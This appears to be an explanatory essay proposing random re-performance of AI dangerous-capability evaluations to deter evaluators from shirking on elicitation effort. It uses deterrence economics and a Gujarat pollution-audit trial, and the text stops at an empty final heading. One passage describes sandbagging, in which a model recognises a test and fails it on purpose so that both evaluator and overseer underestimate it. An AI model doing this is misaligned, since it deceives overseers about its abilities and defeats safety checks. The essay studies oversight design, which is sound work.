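# Random Re-performance of AI Evaluations as a Check on Evaluator Effort

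## Why an overseer would redo an evaluation

In random re-performance, an overseer checks work by repeating a randomly chosen share of finished jobs. The overseer penalises whoever did the original work if the second result differs in a way best explained by poor effort. In artificial intelligence, the jobs would be evaluations that test whether an AI model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network or help somebody build a biological weapon. There is no public record of any organisation running such a scheme for AI evaluations. It remains a proposal, based on practice in other fields and research on how AI tests go wrong.

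### What a low score can mean

An evaluation tests one AI model for one dangerous ability or tendency and ends in a reported result. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) breaks the usual procedure into four steps. The tester works out how the model could cause harm, designs proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful act, tries to get the model to do those tasks, and triggers a response if the model succeeds, such as holding back its release. One proxy task at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, is a simulated computer network called The Last Ones. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) scored models on it by how many of 32 milestones they reached. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*.

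Most of the labour is in the third step, elicitation. A model given a bare instruction and a small computing budget will often fail at tasks it could do under better conditions. Elicitation provides those conditions through better prompts, software tools, a larger budget, repeated attempts, and sometimes further training on the kind of task being tested.

The amount of elicitation an evaluation needs depends on the threat. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety framework, which ties the effort to the resources of the people who might misuse the model. An evaluator worried about a well-funded criminal group should therefore try about as hard as that group would. For the risk that a model does harm on its own initiative, Barnett and Thiergart set a harder standard, which is that the evaluator must get close to the true limit of what the model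 can do. They see no current way to justify a claim that an evaluator has met it.

A high score is therefore stronger evidence about a model's ability than a low one. Unless the answers leaked, a model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, however little effort the tester made. If it fails, either the model or the test may be weak. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's ability but never an upper one. Their example is OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of a set of software flaws in one team's test and 71% after another team gave it better tools. McFadyen and colleagues compare testing a model on a tight computing budget to examining a human expert under severe time pressure. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI ability,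 argues that a claim about what a model can do applies only to one testing set-up unless it comes with an account of how the testers elicited the model's performance.

A low score is also the result that lets a release go ahead, so the reassuring results are the ones for which readers have to trust that the evaluator tried hard enough.

### Why outcomes do not expose a weak test

In most trades, customers notice bad work, as when a new roof leaks. But if an evaluation misses a dangerous ability, the mistake comes to light only when a person or the model itself uses that ability. For the gravest harms, that may happen years after the evaluator finished the work, or never. A year without harm doesn't show whether the evaluation was right, because the model may really have been weak, the developer's safeguards may have held, or nobody with a motive may have tried to cause harm.

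Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for how little a clean record proves when harm is rare. Let p₁ be the chance of harm per trial if the risk is high, and p₀ the chance if the risk is acceptable. After n independent trials without harm, the odds that the risk is high change by the factor

Λ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

A factor of 1 means nobody has learned anything. For 520 test prompts, comparing a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 with one of 1 in 2,000 gives a factor of 0.77, which should barely change anyone's mind.

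Kaur's arithmetic for test prompts also applies when an overseer tries to judge an evaluator by what happens after release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 0.1% chance of causing serious, visible harm within a year if it passed a careful evaluation, and a 0.5% chance if it passed a careless one. An evaluator that carelessly passes 40 models a year still has an 82% chance of a year without incident, compared with 96% for a careful evaluator. One such year multiplies the odds of carelessness by 0.85, so the overseer would need more than fourteen in a row to cut those odds to a tenth. This calculation makes the generous assumption that the 40 outcomes are independent.

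An actual disaster would be stronger evidence of carelessness, because on the same numbers a given model is five times as likely to cause one if its evaluation was careless. But careful evaluators also miss things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some harms appear only in deployment and that pre-release testing cannot anticipate every failure. An overseer who punished every evaluator whose approved model later did damage would partly be punishing bad luck, and only after the damage was done.

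The evaluator's report does not help much either, because a thorough evaluator and one who skimped can both truthfully write that they found no dangerous ability, even though the thorough evaluator's result is much stronger evidence. Kaur extends the formula to any testing procedure by replacing the harm rates with the chance that the procedure draws out harm if the model is dangerous and the chance that it does so if the model is acceptable. In one of Kaur's illustrations these are 90% and 10%, so a failed attempt divides the odds of danger by nine. If the evaluator skimps, so that the first figure falls to 20% and the second is unchanged, a failed attempt lowers the odds by only about 11%.

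### Who can see what

The developer is the company that built the model. The evaluator is the organisation that evaluates it and reports the result. The overseer is the body that checks evaluators by redoing some of their work. Developers also test their own models, but the question of trust is harder when an outside evaluator's report is meant to be conclusive.

The developer knows how it trained the model and has its own test results, and the evaluator knows how hard it tried. The overseer knows less than either. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes what each party can observe, as groundwork for a simulation of the market for AI tests. In its account, regulators cannot observe a model's ability directly and work from leaderboards, technical reports, audits, incident reports and press coverage. It classes test scores as a credence good for customers,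 which is the economists' term for something whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Car repair is the usual example, because the driver often knows only what the mechanic said about the work. Evaluations are arguably worse, since a driver can at least notice if the original fault is still there.

Published evaluation reports disclose little about how much effort went into the evaluations. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) graded 20 reports, dating from October 2023 to February 2025, on disclosure, from 0 for none to 2 for a comprehensive account. The average grade was 1.25 for the scope of the evaluation, 0.35 for access and resources (which includes computing budget, time and funding), and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. These grades measure disclosure, so they are not evidence that anyone's effort was low. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage,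 Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes access to non-public information under one-off contracts whose terms rarely become public, with developers able to influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Its proposed remedies include an "auditor of auditors", which is one candidate for the overseer's role.

An evaluator working for a fixed fee keeps whatever it does not spend on engineers' time and computing. These savings can be substantial, because the most informative tests are often the expensive ones. The evaluator therefore has a financial incentive to shirk, which means putting in less elicitation effort than it agreed to or was paid for while reporting as if it had made the effort.

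Shirking is also hard to detect. AISI describes the choice of computing budget for cyber tests as a trade-off between understating the model's capabilities and spending money on computation that adds nothing. Every honest evaluator has to stop somewhere, so stopping too early looks much like stopping at a sensible point. The developer is unlikely to complain about a low score, since it usually wants one.

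Research on AI testing has mentioned this incentive only in passing. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), which presents a theoretical model of such tests, lists perverse incentives towards low-quality auditing among its open questions. The argument so far depends on shirking being profitable and hard to detect, not on any existing evaluator having shirked.

### Other reasons a test comes out too low

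Shirking is only one of the ways to get a misleadingly low score, and the others call for different remedies.

An unskilled evaluator may spend its whole budget, in good faith, on prompts and tools that do not work very well. From outside, the result looks the same as shirking. But a penalty works by changing how much an evaluator decides to spend, and this one already spends its whole budget. Training it or barring it from this kind of test would work better.

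Bias towards a client is a different fault from shirking. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), which covers the related work of checking whether developers follow their own safety rules, warns that reviewers want to keep large clients and that small firms may feel this pressure most. A biased evaluator might do all the work and then soften the write-up. Bias and shirking will often occur together, because skimping on elicitation saves money and also produces the low score that pleases the client. The difference still matters because an evaluator paid from public funds, with no client to please, can also shirk.

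The model itself can also mislead an overseer who compares the two results. Models can perform worse on tests than in other settings, a pattern that researchers call sandbagging and that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as observed in experiments. Barnett and Thiergart worry about deliberate sandbagging, in which a model recognises a test for dangerous abilities and fails on purpose. If the model hides its ability in both tests, the two low scores agree, which may rightly clear the evaluator but reveals nothing about the model. If the overseer's extra effort overcomes the sandbagging, the scores will differ widely even though the evaluator did everything it had promised.

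### Doing the work again

Re-performance means carrying out an evaluation again. The term comes from financial auditing. *AS 1105*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, lists it as one way to gather evidence, in which an auditor independently repeats a procedure first performed by the company's staff. In AI evaluation, the overseer repeats the work of the evaluator, who is already a checker. Reading the evaluator's records takes less work and can expose a small testing budget or a missing step, but it depends on the records being complete and honest, and on the reader spotting what a better test would have tried. Re-performance produces a new result without the evaluator's involvement, which fits the general rule in *AS 1105* that evidence an auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly.

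A full scheme would run roughly as follows:

1. The overseer announces the sampling rate, r, which is the probability that it will redo any given evaluation, and the penalty for shirking.
2. The evaluator carries out its evaluations and files each result with a description of its method.
3. The overseer draws some of the finished evaluations at random.
4. The developer gives the overseer access to the same model that the evaluator tested, in the same version.
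5. The overseer redoes the test, with at least the effort that the evaluator had promised.
6. The overseer compares the two results and allows for chance, changes to the model, limits that the parties had agreed, and methods that nobody had at the time. What remains is the unexplained gap.
7. If that gap is large, the overseer hears the evaluator's side and, failing a good answer, imposes the penalty.

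Somebody also has to make sure that the overseer does its own work properly, since it faces the same temptation to save effort.

### A running example

The invented example below illustrates the trade-offs. Its figures are not estimates of what any real evaluator charges or how well any real recheck performs.

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations the evaluator does in a year | | 40 |
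| Cost of one evaluation at full effort | | $100,000 |
| Cost of one evaluation at minimal effort | | $40,000 |
| Saving from shirking on one evaluation | c | $60,000 |
| Cost of one re-performance | k | $150,000 |
| Detection probability: chance that re-performance flags shirked work | d | 0.8 |
| False alarm rate: chance that re-performance flags diligent work | a | 0.05 |

Re-performance costs more than the original evaluation here because the overseer has to set up somebody else's test and then test the model at least as thoroughly. The detection probability is below 1 partly because some models are weak. A lazy test and a thorough test of a weak model both produce low scores, so comparing them doesn't reveal the shirking. The false alarm rate is above zero because scores vary from run to run and a second team will sometimes find something that a diligent first team missed.

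An evaluator that shirks on all 40 evaluations keeps an extra $2.4 million a year. Redoing all 40 would cost the overseer $6 million, 50% more than the evaluations themselves cost at full effort. The overseer can therefore check only a sample, and has to make the penalty large enough that the risk of being caught deters shirking.

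## Setting the sampling rate and the penalty

When an overseer redoes only some evaluations, the threat of a penalty has to deter the evaluator from shirking on the rest. The overseer chooses the sampling rate, r, and the penalty, L, which is what the evaluator loses if the overseer concludes that it shirked. Checking fewer evaluations takes less work but requires a larger penalty.

### The deterrence condition

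Suppose the evaluator cares only about its average profit, which economists call being risk-neutral. It receives a fee F for an evaluation that costs C at full effort. If it does the work properly, there is still a chance r that the overseer redoes the evaluation, and then a chance a (the false alarm rate) that the overseer flags it anyway. The evaluator's expected profit is

F − C − r·a·L

If it shirks, it saves c, but the overseer flags rechecked work with the higher probability d:

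F − C + c − r·d·L

Proper work pays at least as well as shirking when

r(d − a)L ≥ c

The left side is the extra penalty an evaluator should expect if it shirks. Only the difference between d and a matters, because the evaluator risks a penalty whether or not it shirks. A recheck that flagged good and bad work equally often would not deter shirking, however large the penalty.

In the running example, c is $60,000, d is 0.8 and a is 0.05, so L must be at least $80,000 divided by r.

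| Sampling rate | Evaluations redone per year | Yearly cost of checking | Smallest penalty that deters | Chance that a diligent evaluator pays a penalty in a given year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | $1.2 million | $400,000 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 4 | $600,000 | $800,000 | 18% |
| 0.05 | 2 | $300,000 | $1.6 million | 10% |

Diligent evaluators also pay penalties because of false alarms. Their expected penalty per evaluation is r·a·L, which is $4,000 in every row because r times L is always $80,000. An evaluator that always works properly therefore needs a fee of at least $104,000 for a job that costs it $100,000, or it will lose money and leave the business. At 40 evaluations a year, the extra fees total $160,000. Whoever pays the fees gets that money back on average if they also collect the penalties.

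A penalty above the minimum raises this cost. At a sampling rate of 0.1, doubling the penalty to $1.6 million doubles the diligent evaluator's expected loss to $8,000 per evaluation. Some margin is still sensible, since at exactly $800,000 the evaluator earns the same whether it works or shirks. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study audits of people who claim benefits or credit, and assume that indifferent claimants do whatever is worst for the auditor. They prove that in some cases no exactly optimal audit policy exists, because the auditor can always get closer to the threshold, but indifferent claimants cheat if the policy is exactly at it.

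A bigger reason for a margin is that the overseer won't know d and a very well. No such scheme is in operation for AI evaluations, so the overseer would have to start from guesses. If d were really 0.5, an $800,000 penalty at a sampling rate of 0.1 would add only $36,000 to the expected cost of shirking, well below the $60,000 saved. The penalty would have to be about $1.33 million to deter shirking. The evaluator also acts on its own estimate of d, which may be lower than the overseer's.

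### Rare checks with heavy penalties

Going by the table, the cheapest scheme is the one with the fewest checks. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, followed this reasoning to its end. In Becker's model, people commit an offence if they expect to do better by it than by their other options. If the offence brings Y, the chance of conviction is p and the punishment is worth f, the offender's expected utility is

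p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y)

For a risk-neutral offender, deterrence depends only on the probability of punishment, p, multiplied by the size of the penalty, f. Since police and courts cost money, society can get the same deterrence for less by cutting p almost to zero and raising f to keep the product the same. The argument is stronger if offenders dislike risk, because a small chance of a huge penalty deters them more than a large chance of a small one. It fails if they enjoy risk. Becker thought serious criminals in the United States did, since the probability of conviction usually affected crime more than the severity of the punishment.

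Taking this literally in the running example would mean something like a sampling rate of 0.001. The overseer would redo one evaluation every 25 years, at an average cost of $6,000 a year, and charge $80 million if it found shirking.

Employers have more freedom than courts to set their own terms, but they don't combine rare checks with severe penalties either. Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989) asked why in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*. In their simplest model, a worker deposits a bond with the employer and forfeits both the bond and the wage if the employer catches them shirking. The cheapest contract combines a market wage, a large bond and no spending on monitoring. Yet about 7% of workers in the private, non-farm American economy were supervisors or inspectors in 1983, and firms looked over every expense claim instead of checking a few and punishing cheats severely. Dickens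 and colleagues thought the most plausible explanations were legal limits on penalty clauses and the damage that harsh punishments do to morale.

They gave less weight to false accusations, arguing that an employer with a reasonably accurate test can still rely on rare checks and large penalties. False accusations probably matter more for AI evaluations, because an honest second team can easily get a different score. At a sampling rate of 0.05, a diligent evaluator has a 10% chance each year of a $1.6 million bill, on work that costs $4 million a year to carry out. Its average loss is the same $160,000 as at the higher rates, but a small firm could not plan around the average when a single bill is that large. It would want a fee well above $104,000, or it would stop doing this kind of work.

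### How much an evaluator can lose

The evaluator's wealth also caps the penalty L, and a contract or a court may set a lower cap. Polinsky and Shavell (1984), in *Optimal use of fines and imprisonment*, credit Becker with showing that the best fine for a risk-neutral offender equals the offender's entire wealth.

If the evaluator can lose at most $500,000 on any one case, the sampling rate has to rise to 0.16 ($80,000 / $500,000). Checking then costs $960,000 a year, 60% more than at a rate of 0.1. If the most the evaluator can lose on a case is below $80,000, it would shirk even if the overseer redid every case.

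The overseer can instead try to give the evaluator more to lose. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, considered this for police officers and other enforcers who might take bribes. Olken (2017), in *Corruption Lecture*, sets out their argument. An enforcer earns a wage w and could earn v in another job. Somebody offers a bribe b. With probability p the employer finds out, and the enforcer loses both the bribe and the job and goes to earn v elsewhere. Otherwise the enforcer keeps the bribe and the wage. Refusing the bribe is just as good as taking it when

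w = p·v + (1 − p)(b + w)

which rearranges to

w − v = b(1 − p)/p

The enforcer has to earn this much more than the market rate for the threat of dismissal to work. In the running example, with a sampling rate of 0.1, the chance of catching one shirked evaluation is 0.08, so the premium is 11.5 times the $60,000 saving, or $690,000. This is $110,000 less than the $800,000 penalty. The enforcer in this model forfeits the bribe, whereas the evaluator keeps its saving, which accounts for $60,000 of the difference. The other $50,000 is there because the formula leaves out false alarms.

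Barring an evaluator from the trade is a serious threat only if the trade is profitable. If evaluators compete on price until their fees barely cover their costs, they lose little by leaving. A buyer who always takes the lowest bid may therefore weaken the penalty.

Paying everybody a premium is expensive, so Becker and Stigler suggested charging the enforcer an entry fee equal to the premium. The enforcer then earns the market rate overall but still has a lot to lose. For an evaluator, the fee would be a deposit that the overseer returns if it finds no shirking. With deposits, Becker's advice to check as rarely as possible applies again in theory. Olken points out that in practice large entry fees would encourage the state to dismiss people without cause, so some real checking has to remain.

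Giving forfeited deposits to a charity doesn't solve this problem. As Dickens and colleagues explain, an employer that gains nothing from the money can still threaten to forfeit it unless the worker accepts lower pay or worse conditions. An overseer holding an evaluator's $800,000 would have the same leverage. To protect the evaluator, a third party would have to judge whether it had really shirked, which is difficult even for the overseer. When bonds are limited, the employer in Dickens and colleagues' model can only raise pay, monitor more, or do some of both.

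### A fine for each case or one large loss

The deterrence condition assumes a separate fine for every flagged evaluation. The obvious alternative is a single large penalty, such as revoking the accreditation the evaluator needs to do this work. The two penalties have very different effects on an evaluator that is considering shirking on many evaluations.

Take a sampling rate of 0.1, and suppose the evaluator loses its accreditation at the end of the year if the overseer has flagged it at least once. The overseer flags a diligent evaluation with probability 0.005 and a shirked one with probability 0.08. An evaluator that shirks on m of its 40 evaluations therefore keeps its accreditation with probability

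0.92^m × 0.995^(40 − m)

With no shirking this is 82%. The loss needed for deterrence is the money saved divided by the added chance of losing accreditation.

| Evaluations shirked | Saving | Added chance of losing accreditation | Loss that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60,000 | 6 percentage points | $1.0 million |
| 10 | $600,000 | 44 points | $1.3 million |
| 20 | $1.2 million | 65 points | $1.9 million |
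| 40 | $2.4 million | 78 points | $3.1 million |

The required loss grows because an evaluator can lose its accreditation only once. The first shirked evaluation adds about 6 percentage points to the risk. By the fortieth, the evaluator is almost certain to lose its accreditation anyway, so shirking once more adds only 0.3 of a point while still saving $60,000. The threat of losing an accreditation worth $1.0 million would therefore deter an evaluator from shirking one evaluation a year but not from shirking all of them. With a separate fine for each case, the expected penalty is the same for every shirked evaluation, so a fine of $800,000 per case deters any amount of shirking.

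Economists call this a failure of marginal deterrence. Dickens and colleagues, who credit the point to George Stigler, give the example of a thief who faces execution for taking $10 and so might as well take $10,000.

The single loss also costs diligent evaluators more. Each year they have an 18% chance of losing an asset worth $3.1 million, so their expected cost is about $560,000, compared with $160,000 under separate fines. More checking can raise that cost. If the overseer redid all 40 evaluations, even a diligent evaluator would have an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. Good work would then do little to lower the chance of the loss, so the loss needed to deter wholesale shirking would rise to nearly $19 million.

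Requiring two flags before withdrawing accreditation cuts a diligent evaluator's yearly risk of losing it to under 2%. But the first flag then carries no penalty, so the loss from the second must be about $5.0 million to deter an evaluator from shirking a single evaluation. On these figures, it looks better to fine evaluators for each flagged case and withdraw accreditation only from those the overseer flags repeatedly.

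An accreditation is also worth only the future profit it brings. For a three-year ban to cost an evaluator $3.1 million, ignoring interest, each of the 120 evaluations it missed would have to bring in about $26,000 more profit than the evaluator could make from other work.

### Hidden facts and hidden effort

Economists have a separate body of theory on when to pay to check a report, called costly state verification. It began with *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979). In Townsend's model, one party, in the standard case a firm that has borrowed money, has an income that depends on chance. Nobody else can see that income without paying for an audit, which always reveals the truth. If audits follow a fixed rule, the best contract looks like ordinary debt. The firm owes a fixed amount and is audited if and only if it reports that it cannot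 pay.

Townsend then showed that random audits can do better. Suppose income is either high or low, and the lender audits every report of low income. A firm with high income that lies is certain to lose everything, so it strictly prefers to tell the truth. The lender can therefore save money by auditing fewer low reports, and will still get honest answers until the audit rate is so low that the firm is indifferent between lying and telling the truth.

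Later papers, including Border and Sobel (1987) and Mookherjee and Png (1989), extended the result. *Sorting the Good Guys from Bad* (Menichini and Simmons, 2008) summarises these two papers, which both found that random audits can often produce honesty at a lower cost than auditing every suspicious report. Mookherjee and Png assumed that the reporter is risk-averse and concluded that the best contract strictly rewards truthful reporting. In Border and Sobel's model, the reporter is risk-neutral and the poorest reporters get no such reward.

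A reward works in the same way as a penalty, by widening the difference between what honest and dishonest reporters can expect. Suppose the overseer pays a bonus B whenever it redoes an evaluation and doesn't flag it, much as a trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, paid for accuracy. The condition becomes

r(d − a)(L + B) ≥ c

With the penalty capped at $500,000, a bonus of $300,000 would bring the sampling rate back down from 0.16 to 0.1. But a diligent evaluator would collect an average of $28,500 in bonuses per evaluation, or $1.14 million a year, while the lower sampling rate would save only $360,000. The bonus makes sense only if the overseer can recover most of it by cutting the basic fee, and part of the evaluator's income would then depend on chance.

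Limited wealth affects these models too. Snyder (1999), in *Bounding the benefits of stochastic auditing*, considers a lender who needs to get back K on average from a project whose average return is M. The borrower can never pay more than the project earned. Suppose the lender audits a reported return of z with probability q. A borrower who really earned x can report z and pay at most x after an audit or z without one, so its expected payment is no more than q·x + z. No contract can get more than this from a borrower who is free to lie. Averaging over all the possible returns gives K ≤ q·M + z, and therefore

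q ≥ (K − z)/M

If the lender needs 50 and the average return is 100, it has to audit at least half of the borrowers who report earning nothing. Snyder's result also rules out replacing audits with very large rewards for honesty.

AI evaluations differ from these models because a shirking evaluator hides how hard it tried. Townsend's borrower knows a fact and may lie about it, but the evaluator may report a true fact, such as that the AI solved 20% of the tasks in the test. It probably doesn't know what a thorough test would have found, so it cannot be sure whether a recheck would expose it. Townsend notes that other economists had studied such hidden actions, in some cases allowing the observer to make mistakes.

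Redoing the evaluation produces another score, from which the overseer has to infer how much effort the evaluator probably made. By contrast, an audit in Townsend's model would have a detection probability of 1 and no false alarms, so the deterrence condition would reduce to r·L ≥ c. At a sampling rate of 0.1, the penalty could be $600,000, and honest evaluators would never pay it. Das and colleagues' finding that higher penalties can only help the auditor also depends on audits never accusing an honest person. With false alarms, every increase in the penalty beyond what deterrence requires adds to diligent evaluators' costs.

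Most of this theory also assumes that the overseer will carry out the checks it has announced, even when everybody behaves and the checks would only use up resources.

### Spot checks on people who judge quality

The closest match to re-performance is research on students who mark each other's work. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) studies people who can judge an essay in two ways. They can read it carefully, which takes effort but gives useful information about its quality. Or they can glance at its length or count its grammatical mistakes, which takes no effort but gives information the teacher doesn't want. An AI evaluator has similar shortcuts, such as running the model once on default settings or using the previous model's score as a guide.

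With probability p, the teacher obtains a trusted mark for the essay and rewards the student according to how the two marks compare. Otherwise the student gets a fixed reward W. Write y(careful) for the average reward when the teacher checks a careful student, y(lazy) for the same average when the student makes no effort, and e for the cost of effort. A careful student expects

p·y(careful) + (1 − p)·W − e

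and a lazy one expects

p·y(lazy) + (1 − p)·W

The fixed reward cancels out. Gao and colleagues' Lemma 1 says that the smallest checking probability at which careful work is always the best choice satisfies

p·y(careful) − e = p·y(lazy)

or, rearranged, p = e / [y(careful) − y(lazy)].

This is the deterrence condition in different notation. If the only consequence of a check is a possible penalty L, a diligent evaluator's average reward from being checked is −a·L and a shirker's is −d·L. The difference is (d − a)L, so the smallest sampling rate that deters shirking is c / [(d − a)L]. Gao and colleagues also assume that an evaluator who was certain to be checked would do the work, which in the running example requires a penalty of more than $80,000.

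Trusted marks are expensive, and one possible alternative is to have evaluators check one another. Many schemes, known as peer prediction, pay people according to how well their reports match or predict other people's. All of them have the weakness that everybody can agree by relying on information that takes little effort to get. Gao and colleagues combined such schemes with spot checks and asked how many checks it would take to make careful marking by everybody the best outcome for all the students. Every scheme they knew of that doesn't need detailed statistics in advance required at least as many checks as combining spot checks with a fixed reward. For some of the schemes, their proof needs a mild technical condition on the scoring rule.

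An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose two evaluators test the same model, and each gets $20,000 if their results agree and the overseer doesn't recheck them. The penalty is $800,000, and without the agreement payment a sampling rate of 0.1 would be enough to deter shirking. Now suppose both shirk and get the same low score. If one of them starts to work properly, it gets a higher score, disagrees with the other and loses the $20,000. Working properly therefore costs it $80,000 instead of $60,000, and the sampling rate has to rise to about 0.13 to make that worthwhile.

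The overseer could require only that both evaluators do better when both work than when both shirk. But thorough tests vary, so two diligent evaluators might agree only 90% of the time, while two lazy ones always agree. The required rate is then about 0.103, still above 0.1.

This result is about paying for agreement. The overseer could still compare evaluators and use their disagreements to decide where to look. Gao and colleagues held the checking probability fixed whatever the students reported. A later summary, *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2020), names checks that depend on the reports as a promising next step. Gao and colleagues also ignored the cost of rewards, which is reasonable for marks in a course but not for payments to a company.

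### Whether the overseer's result is unbiased

Gao and colleagues assume that trusted marks are noisy but unbiased (right on average). This may be fair for a teacher marking an essay, but it is doubtful for an AI evaluation, where even a careful test can miss an ability and more effort tends to produce a higher score.

The overseer's result is therefore likely to understate what the model can do. If the overseer and the evaluator share a blind spot, or the model hides its ability from both, the overseer's score will be low even when the evaluator shirked, which reduces the detection probability. If that probability fell to 0.4 in the running example, the penalty at a sampling rate of 0.1 would have to rise from $800,000 to $1.7 million.

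The overseer's result may overstate what a diligent evaluator would have found, because the overseer has a larger budget or newer methods. Suppose this raises the detection probability to 0.9 but also the false alarm rate to 0.3. The penalty needed for deterrence rises only modestly, to $1.0 million, but the expected cost to a diligent evaluator, c·a/(d − a), rises from $4,000 to $30,000 per evaluation. The scheme still deters shirking, but it also penalizes a lot of good work.

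Deterrence can work even if the second result is biased, as long as the average penalty for shirking is sufficiently larger than the average penalty for working. If the overseer's methods always added ten points to a score, the overseer could simply subtract them. But the effect of extra effort varies too much for a standard correction. GPT-4 Turbo's score jumped from 5% to 71% when a second team gave it better tools, while another model might have gained almost nothing from the same tools.

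Gao and colleagues' model also assumes that a lazy student makes the best possible guess at what the teacher will say. Evaluators could do the same. If the overseer penalises only results that are much too low, a shirker can run a quick test and add a few points to the score before reporting it. The overseer should therefore estimate d for an evaluator that is trying to avoid detection. An evaluator that knows the overseer's methods can also avoid penalties by using only those methods, but then neither will find what the methods miss.

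## What random rechecks have achieved in other fields

The deterrence condition assumes that evaluators weigh a small chance of a recheck against the effort they would save. Researchers have tested whether real inspectors and officials behave this way by randomly choosing who faces checks. The trial most similar to re-performance took place in Gujarat, India, where a second team repeated some of the pollution auditors' measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

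### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits three times a year and measures what comes out of the chimneys and drains. Before the trial, each factory in the study chose and paid its own auditor. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the trial. At that price, auditors were probably inventing some of their readings.

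The researchers and the regulator divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, they made four changes, which covered the audits of 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings. Auditors knew the rate, but the visits were unannounced. The college staff measured the same pollutants in the same places, with a median delay of 10 days.
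- In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the rechecks.

The pay formula started with the difference between the two readings for each pollutant, p:

Δ(p) = (auditor's reading − recheck reading) / standard deviation of the recheck readings

The researchers averaged these differences over six measures of water pollution and, separately, over three air pollutants. The accuracy index was the mean of the two averages:

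Δ(all) = [Δ(water) + Δ(air)] / 2

An index of 0 means the auditor's readings agreed with the rechecks on average, and −1 means they were one standard deviation too low. Because the differences are signed, accidental errors in both directions tend to cancel out, but consistently low readings do not.

The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000. A weakness of paying by rank is that half the auditors would still have earned the top rate if all of them had kept inventing readings.

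Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particles in the air, they reported 93% of plants as within the limit and placed 73% in a narrow band just below it. In the rechecks, 41% were within the limit and 19% were in that band. Auditors in the reformed scheme were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, but about 5% of readings were still false.

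Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. The same firm reported compliance less often at plants in the reformed scheme than at ordinary plants. These firms evidently knew how to take accurate readings, so a lack of skill cannot explain the false reports.

About six months after the last audits, factories in the reformed group also polluted less than those in the ordinary group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. A few very dirty plants in the ordinary group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated difference fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think those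 readings were genuine.

### How much the rechecks contributed

The trial cannot show how much of this improvement came from the rechecks. Plants in the reformed group got random assignment, central pay and rechecks all at once, and the sample was too small to test each change separately.

Duflo and colleagues think rechecks alone would have been a weak incentive. If factories had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have continued to bring auditors business. Higher pay without rechecks would probably have failed too, because auditors could have kept the money or passed some of it to their clients. The researchers cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high, as Becker and Stigler's argument would predict.

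India has since adopted one part of the package more widely. Its Environment Audit Rules of 2025 assign registered auditors at random, according to a summary by the education company Vision IAS, *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025).

The timing of the changes in Gujarat gives some idea of what incentive pay added. Auditors in the reformed scheme reported more pollution than the others from the start, although they faced no announced penalty for inaccuracy in the first year. Their readings then drifted down, probably because the plants were getting cleaner. When incentive pay began, reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary group. This suggests that incentive pay made auditors report more honestly, but the evidence is weaker than for the main results. Incentive pay was not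 randomly assigned, so the researchers had to assume that nothing else changed for the reformed group at the same time.

There is also tentative evidence that the rechecks had an effect of their own. Near the end of the trial, Duflo and colleagues rechecked some plants under the old system, where auditors had no reason to expect it. Audit firms that had recently had a client rechecked then reported more accurately at plants under the old system, but not at plants in the reformed scheme. They attribute this to the auditors having just learned that a recheck could happen anywhere.

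The bonus was probably too small to explain the improvement. The researchers estimated that taking the readings properly added 26,000 rupees to the cost of an audit, in travel, sampling and laboratory fees. Falling from the top pay band to the bottom cost an auditor only 17,500 rupees per audit, so an auditor thinking only of that year's pay would have made more money by skipping the readings. Auditors may also have feared losing later work or their licence. The regulator could already disqualify auditors who filed false reports, and the rechecks made it more likely to catch them.

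### When only the chance of an audit changes

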